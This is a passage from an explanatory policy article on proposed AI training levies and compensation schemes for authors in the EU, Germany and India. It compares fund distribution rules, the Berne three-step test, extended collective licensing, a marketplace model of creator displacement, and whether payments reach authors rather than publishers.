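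The larger part of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Authors and performers could not waive their claim, and only a society could collect it. A smaller but "significant" fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media. These institutions look after much of the public content that developers use, and a scheme that paid only registered authors would give them little.

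The proposed levy would remove the need to measure each text's use in training, but it would not cover retrieval or grounding. A publisher could still charge an AI search engine for each use of an article, and would still need usage reports to do so.

Open Future leaves the percentages for later discussion. In an invented example, companies earn €20 billion a year from model access in the EU and pay a 1.5% levy, which raises €300 million. Two-thirds of that, €200 million, goes to creators and rightsholders. Half of the €200 million is reserved for authors and performers, and writers get half of the reserved part, or €50 million. Divided among 500,000 writers, that averages €100 each before costs.

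Defining revenue would also take some work, because a company may build its own model into a free search engine and never sell access to it. The proposal mentions "deemed model access", presumably for such cases, but leaves the unit of use undecided. The company might therefore have to measure how much people used the model, though not which texts the model drew on.

### Mistral's offer

The French AI developer Mistral called for a levy in March 2026. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe* that the EU's opt-out system had proved unworkable and left both rightsholders and developers dissatisfied. The levy would apply to all commercial providers of AI models in Europe, including foreign ones, and would finance new cultural work. According to Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026), Mensch wanted the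 levy to protect companies from liability for training on material accessible online. Companies would still negotiate licences for other uses.

Reports differ on the rate. Mistral's head of external affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, told AFP that the company had in mind 1% to 1.5% of revenue. Torregano (2026), in *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture*, gave 3% to 5%. On €20 billion of annual revenue, a 5% levy would raise €800 million a year more than a 1% levy. Torregano added that the French music society Sacem cautiously welcomed the idea, while producers preferred voluntary licences.

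Mistral would benefit from the legal protection. In February the French news site Mediapart accused it of training on copyrighted books, including *Harry Potter*. Mistral told AFP that it respects opt-outs but that popular works are difficult to exclude completely because they appear so often online. For a company facing such accusations, 1% of revenue could be a very good price for protection from lawsuits. Authors therefore have reason to be wary of the rate, though this doesn't make the levy itself a bad idea.

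Mistral has since refined its plan, telling the European Commission that a levy should cover the main training run and that companies should buy licences for fine-tuning and retrieval. Open Future consulted Mistral, among other companies, on the November proposal, but takes sole responsibility for the result.

### Few supporters so far

A levy has little organised support. Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026) sorted the 432 responses to the Commission's call for evidence on copyright. Only seven, including Open Future's own, backed a levy on AI providers, while 125 preferred direct licensing, another 76 wanted collecting societies to handle the licences, and 40 opposed any new payment. Open Future used a language model to classify the responses and warns that the counts are approximate, but errors are unlikely to be large enough to change the overall pattern.

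Collecting societies would probably handle much of the money from a levy, yet they helped lead the call for a rule requiring a licence for training by default. Such a rule would give them bargaining power, whereas politicians could set a levy at 1% and never raise it.

The seven differ somewhat. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, a German research institute, wants a flat-rate levy as a temporary measure while the EU prepares a larger reform. It wants that reform to give rightsholders new exclusive rights over training and deployment, but for training on content collected from the web, they would have only a claim to fair compensation.

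Germany's government made its own proposal in November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, reports that AI companies would pay when their systems generate content in the EU, whether or not the output contains a recognisable work. Justice minister Stefanie Hubig argues that EU law applies to content generated in the EU, wherever the company trained the model. Authors would no longer have to prove that a company had trained on their works. The government had not published its proposal by 28 November.

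The German plan could bring back measurement in another form. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* that payment would be due when AI content competes directly with human work, but the plan does not define direct competition or explain how to calculate the fee. A chatbot's news summary may well replace a visit to a newspaper, while a corrected email replaces nothing an author sells, and a birthday poem is somewhere in between. If only competing output counts, somebody has to decide what share of a company's revenue comes from it. A flat percentage of all revenue avoids this problem but also charges companies for output that doesn't compete, such as corrected emails.

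More EU governments are calling for stronger copyright, which need not mean a levy. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) counted 11 on 17 November, and *15 EU-Staaten wollen Urheberrecht an KI-Zeitalter anpassen* (2026) counted 15 three days later. The Commission may propose legislation in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

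### India's stalled licence

In December 2025, a committee appointed by India's industry department went further than any European government. It recommended a mandatory blanket licence for training on all lawfully accessed works, with no opt-out for rightsholders, according to Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025). AI companies would pay a revenue-linked royalty to a new central body, CRCAT, and rightsholders would have to register their works to receive a share.

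According to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), the committee rejected both a free exception for text and data mining, which large technology companies favoured, and voluntary licensing, which creators favoured. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* reports that Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out.

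Companies would owe royalties only after they commercialised their AI tools, according to Informist's *Govt recommends blanket licence for AI cos to use copyright protected works* (2025). This addresses a concern of the Dutch-based copyright scholar Martin Senftleben, who warns that payment before training puts the cost at the wrong stage and could hold back innovation. In *Removing Copyright Obstacles to AI Training While Ensuring Author Remuneration*, he weighs authors' pay against society's interest in unbiased, high-quality AI. A start-up with no customers would pay nothing under the Indian, Mistral or Open Future plan, but authors would also get nothing from a start-up that trained on their work and then failed.

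Registration would make CRCAT's job easier because rightsholders would have to identify themselves. The *Bartz* administrator had to search for almost 600,000 possible rightsholders. But people who never hear about the register, or find it too much trouble, would lose their share to those who sign up. Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* criticises the plan for paying registered rightsholders without recognising the wider information commons, which includes Wikipedia.

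None of this is law. The government had said that a second working paper would appear by February 2026, but it was still unwritten in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, in a case between the news agency ANI and OpenAI, the Delhi High Court gave the first Indian decision to consider whether training infringes copyright. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the decision a narrow escape for OpenAI.

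### Dividing the fund

A levy determines who pays but not how much each author receives. Suppose again that writers have €50 million to share. In this invented example, there are 500,000 registered writers. Each year, their books earn €10 billion in sales, libraries lend the books 500 million times, and collecting societies already pay the writers €250 million for photocopying, private copying and similar uses.

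Three of the writers are quite different:

- A novelist has €500,000 in book sales, 20,000 library loans and €500 from a collecting society.
- A textbook author has €100,000 in sales, 200 loans and €4,000 from a society, because schools often copy the book.
- A blogger has no sales or loans and gets €40 from a society.

| Distribution rule | Novelist | Textbook author | Blogger |
|---|---|---|---|
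| In proportion to sales | €2,500 | €500 | €0 |
| In proportion to library loans | €2,000 | €20 | €0 |
| In proportion to existing society payments | €100 | €800 | €8 |
| Equal shares | €100 | €100 | €100 |
| 5,000 grants of €10,000 | €10,000 or nothing | €10,000 or nothing | €10,000 or nothing |

The AI companies pay the same amount in every row. The novelist would get 25 times as much under a sales rule as under equal shares, so the choice of rule matters far more to them than whether the levy is 1% or 1.5%.

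Sales figures are easy to find for books but are a poor guide to AI use. Like page views, they would also fall for works that chatbots replaced. Library loans favour popular novels and children's books, and leave out journalists and anyone who writes only for the web. Many countries also have no system for paying authors for loans.

Dividing the levy in line with existing payments would be quickest and cheapest, because societies already have the names, bank details and amounts. But it would also repeat every gap in the old data. A poet whom the photocopying surveys missed would lose out again, while textbook authors would gain because teachers photocopy their books, whether or not those books were useful to an AI company.

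Equal shares need no data beyond a list of writers, but somebody has to decide who belongs on it. Someone can generate a few articles with a chatbot in minutes and apply. If the list grew from 500,000 names to a million, each genuine writer's payment would halve to €50. Requiring a minimum record of published work would help, but a strict requirement would exclude many bloggers and beginners.

Grants require no measurement of past use. A committee picks projects, and 5,000 grants would reach one writer in 100. Mensch's fund for new cultural work would presumably operate like this. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) also proposes a levy-financed fund to support the open information ecosystem, which explicitly creates no individual right to payment. Grants can support small languages and unprofitable work that the other rules would miss, but they don't compensate the people whose texts the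 companies used. Retired authors and heirs would probably get nothing, while a young writer with no published work could receive €10,000.

A society could combine rules to limit the damage from any one of them. If it paid out half the money in proportion to existing payments and half in equal shares, the novelist would get €100, the textbook author €450 and the blogger €54. These sums still don't depend on how much an AI model learned from each writer. But they are easy to calculate and hard for an AI company to manipulate, and they reveal nothing about anyone's conversations.

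Before any of these rules applies, the fund also has to divide its money among writers, musicians, photographers and film-makers. Training models with and without each category of work could help a little with text, but experiments on a language model can't determine what a photographer should get from a company that sells image generation. The parties would most likely have to negotiate, as they do at Kopinor.

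### Can a state take away the right to refuse?

Copyright normally lets an author refuse permission to use a work. A levy that replaces the opt-out would turn this right into a claim for money. Some forms of compulsory collective management leave more control, because a society that negotiates for everyone can still refuse to grant a licence, which it can't do under a statutory licence.

The three-step test in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets states make exceptions to copyright only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. The two-part critique published by Wolters Kluwer applies each step to a statutory licence for AI training.

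A licence covering almost every work that a developer might download does not look like a special case. A World Trade Organization panel interpreting a related treaty required exceptions to be clearly defined and narrow. But exceptions for private copying have survived, even though private copying also affects huge numbers of works. The outcome depends on how precisely the law defines the purpose and nature of the permitted use. An exception for "copying lawfully accessible texts to train a model" would have a better chance of qualifying than one for "using texts for AI".

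The second condition is easier to meet than it may seem. Senftleben argues that the test should be based on the commercial value of the individual work. One novel's share of a training corpus is worth very little ($8.67 when $1 billion was divided according to token count), so preventing the author from selling that use hardly interferes with the normal market for the novel. This would change if the exception also allowed an AI company to display passages or produce direct substitutes.

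On the last condition, Senftleben argues that fair payment can prevent unreasonable harm. Even a broad exception may pass if the payment is adequate and authors can still opt out. A levy without an opt-out meets only the payment requirement. Advocate General Szpunar's view that the existing text and data mining exception is compatible with the test does not settle whether such a levy would pass, because that exception lets authors refuse commercial uses.

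Open Future would let authors refuse by restricting access. This suits a newspaper with subscribers, but a poet who publishes free poems online and objects to AI training would have to hide them from readers too. Even that might not work if fans reposted the poems. Geiger accepts the loss of the opt-out in exchange for guaranteed payment. Infojustice summarises his argument as being that neither American fair use nor the EU's opt-out reliably gets authors paid, so a mandatory payment is closer to what human rights law requires. An author who needs the money may agree, but someone who objects to AI training on principle is unlikely to.

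The Wolters Kluwer critique adds that a licence limited to copying would not fully protect companies. A Munich court has found that a model's memorisation of its training texts can infringe copyright. A law that also covered answers repeating those texts would be more useful to developers but more likely to fail the test. Mistral's proposed protection for training would therefore still leave the company open to some claims over its chatbot's answers.

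Axhamn (2025), in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*, says that the Berne Convention may not cover temporary copies, and regards any copies made during machine learning as temporary. If both points are right, the treaty, including its three steps, may not restrict a levy on that part of the process. This would help countries outside the EU more than those inside it, because EU law expressly protects authors against temporary copying too. A corpus is also hard to describe as temporary if the developer stores it for years to train later models.

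### Extended licences keep the opt-out but not much else

Axhamn examines extended collective licences as a way to clear the rights for training. Such a licence avoids part of this dispute because authors can normally withdraw. Wolters Kluwer reports that societies prefer this approach, and the critique calls it potentially the most balanced compromise.

EU law currently lets each country extend a licence only within its own borders. Denmark's licence, for example, does not cover texts copied in Ireland. A developer working across Europe could therefore need several national licences, each with its own price and exclusions, while an EU levy would need only one calculation.

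National law also can't override the text and data mining exception, so an extended licence can require payment only for works whose owners have opted out of the exception. An author who wants to be paid has to opt out of the exception but not out of the licence.

Withdrawing a work is difficult after training. Spain's abandoned plan required developers to stop using a withdrawn work within ten working days but did not explain how to remove it from a finished model. Under the plan, a developer with a direct licence might also have had to pay twice. An EU levy could also make developers pay twice, unless the law let them deduct what they had already paid for training licences.

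### How payment could cost creators their sales

Paying creators can also change how AI companies treat their work. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) show this in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, using a mathematical model of an online marketplace such as Shutterstock, which sells photographs and offers an image generator trained on them.

The marketplace in the model has two creators, one better than the other. It sets one price for their works and another for AI-generated ones. Customers have different tastes, and they value a creator's work less the further it is from what they want. The AI matches each customer's taste exactly. Creators have to cover the cost of staying on the marketplace. If they leave, they take their training data with them, which makes the AI worse.

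An invented example with 100 customers follows the model's rules. A perfectly matching work is worth $6 if it comes from the weaker creator, $8 if it comes from the stronger one and $7 if it comes from the AI. A poor match reduces the value of a creator's work by up to $10. Creators receive half the revenue from their own sales, and the weaker one needs $40 to stay.

| | No payment for training | Creators also share half of the AI revenue |
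|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's work | $4.00 | $7.50 |
| Price of an AI work | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 20 | 0 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 40 | 5 |
| Customers of the AI | 40 | 95 |
| Weaker creator's income | $40 | $166 |
| Stronger creator's income | $80 | $185 |
| Marketplace's income | $400 | $351 |

Without payment for training, the marketplace has to protect the weaker creator's sales, because at any price above $4 this creator would earn less than $40 and leave. Once AI revenue covers the creator's costs, the marketplace no longer needs those sales. It can then raise the price of human work and steer customers to the AI, which brings in more per sale, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

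The harm here is unusual because both creators earn more in the second column. The weaker one now has no customers and only supplies training data. Customers are worse off because human work costs more and the AI's price equals the full value of what they buy. Luo and colleagues find that the total benefit still rises, because more customers get something that matches their taste. A marketplace free to choose might still refuse to pay creators, since its own income falls.

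The result holds when prompting the AI takes moderate effort, but customers return to the creators if prompting takes too much effort. The result also depends on how the marketplace divides the money from the AI. A creator whose works add little to the AI can afford to stay if all creators get equal shares, but may earn too little and leave if each is paid according to their contribution.

This mechanism would not apply directly to a levy on chatbots. OpenAI does not set the price of novels, and a novelist can't withdraw training data by closing a shop. The fund would also pay authors whether or not they stayed on any company's platform. The model is more relevant to a platform that sells books or articles next to its own AI-generated ones. For most writers, its main lesson is that a policy can increase payments for training while reducing readership, or the reverse.

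### Does the money reach authors?

Many authors transfer their copyright to a publisher, so payments to "rightsholders" may never reach them. Elena Izyumenko of the University of Amsterdam examined this problem in *A Human Right to AI Remuneration?* (October 2026). Rijo reports that Izyumenko thinks it only fair for creators to share in the value of AI, but objects when people use creators' human rights to defend payments to publishers.

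The objection depends on who holds the right. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects authors' moral and material interests in their works, and a company that bought the copyright is not the author. In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament described widespread copyright infringement by AI companies as a violation of creators' fundamental rights. Stronger copyright would not necessarily remedy that violation, because the extra money could stay with publishers, record labels and film studios.

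Izyumenko also finds weaknesses in the usual remedies, including a general AI levy for culture and a residual right, a claim to payment that creators keep after transferring their copyright. Judging by the table of distribution rules, one weakness of a cultural levy is that the fund can give grants to people whose works no company used. A residual right would pay the right people, but most of them may receive very little.

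The legal design can still make a large difference to what authors receive. Suppose training on a textbook earns €100. The author gets €15 if the contract gives the publisher 85%, but €50 if the law reserves half for the author, as some European schemes for paid exceptions do. *Remuneration for AI Training* similarly proposes that companies offering generative AI for media work, and media companies using it, should pay collecting societies, which could then pay journalists directly instead of through their employers.

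A claim to payment that authors cannot waive protects those with little bargaining power, but it doesn't suit those who want to give their work away. In his opinion on Belgium's streaming law, Szpunar accepted a similar claim only if rightsholders could still allow the use free of charge. An EU law could set its own rule, and the share Open Future proposes for open knowledge projects would at least send some money to the places where authors who give their work away publish.

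Publishers could also recover part of a reserved share through other contract terms. A publisher that expects a novelist to receive €100 a year from the fund might offer a slightly smaller advance. The effect of such small sums would be hard to notice, but if the levy became a serious source of income, authors' organisations would have to watch advances and royalties as closely as the fund's payments.
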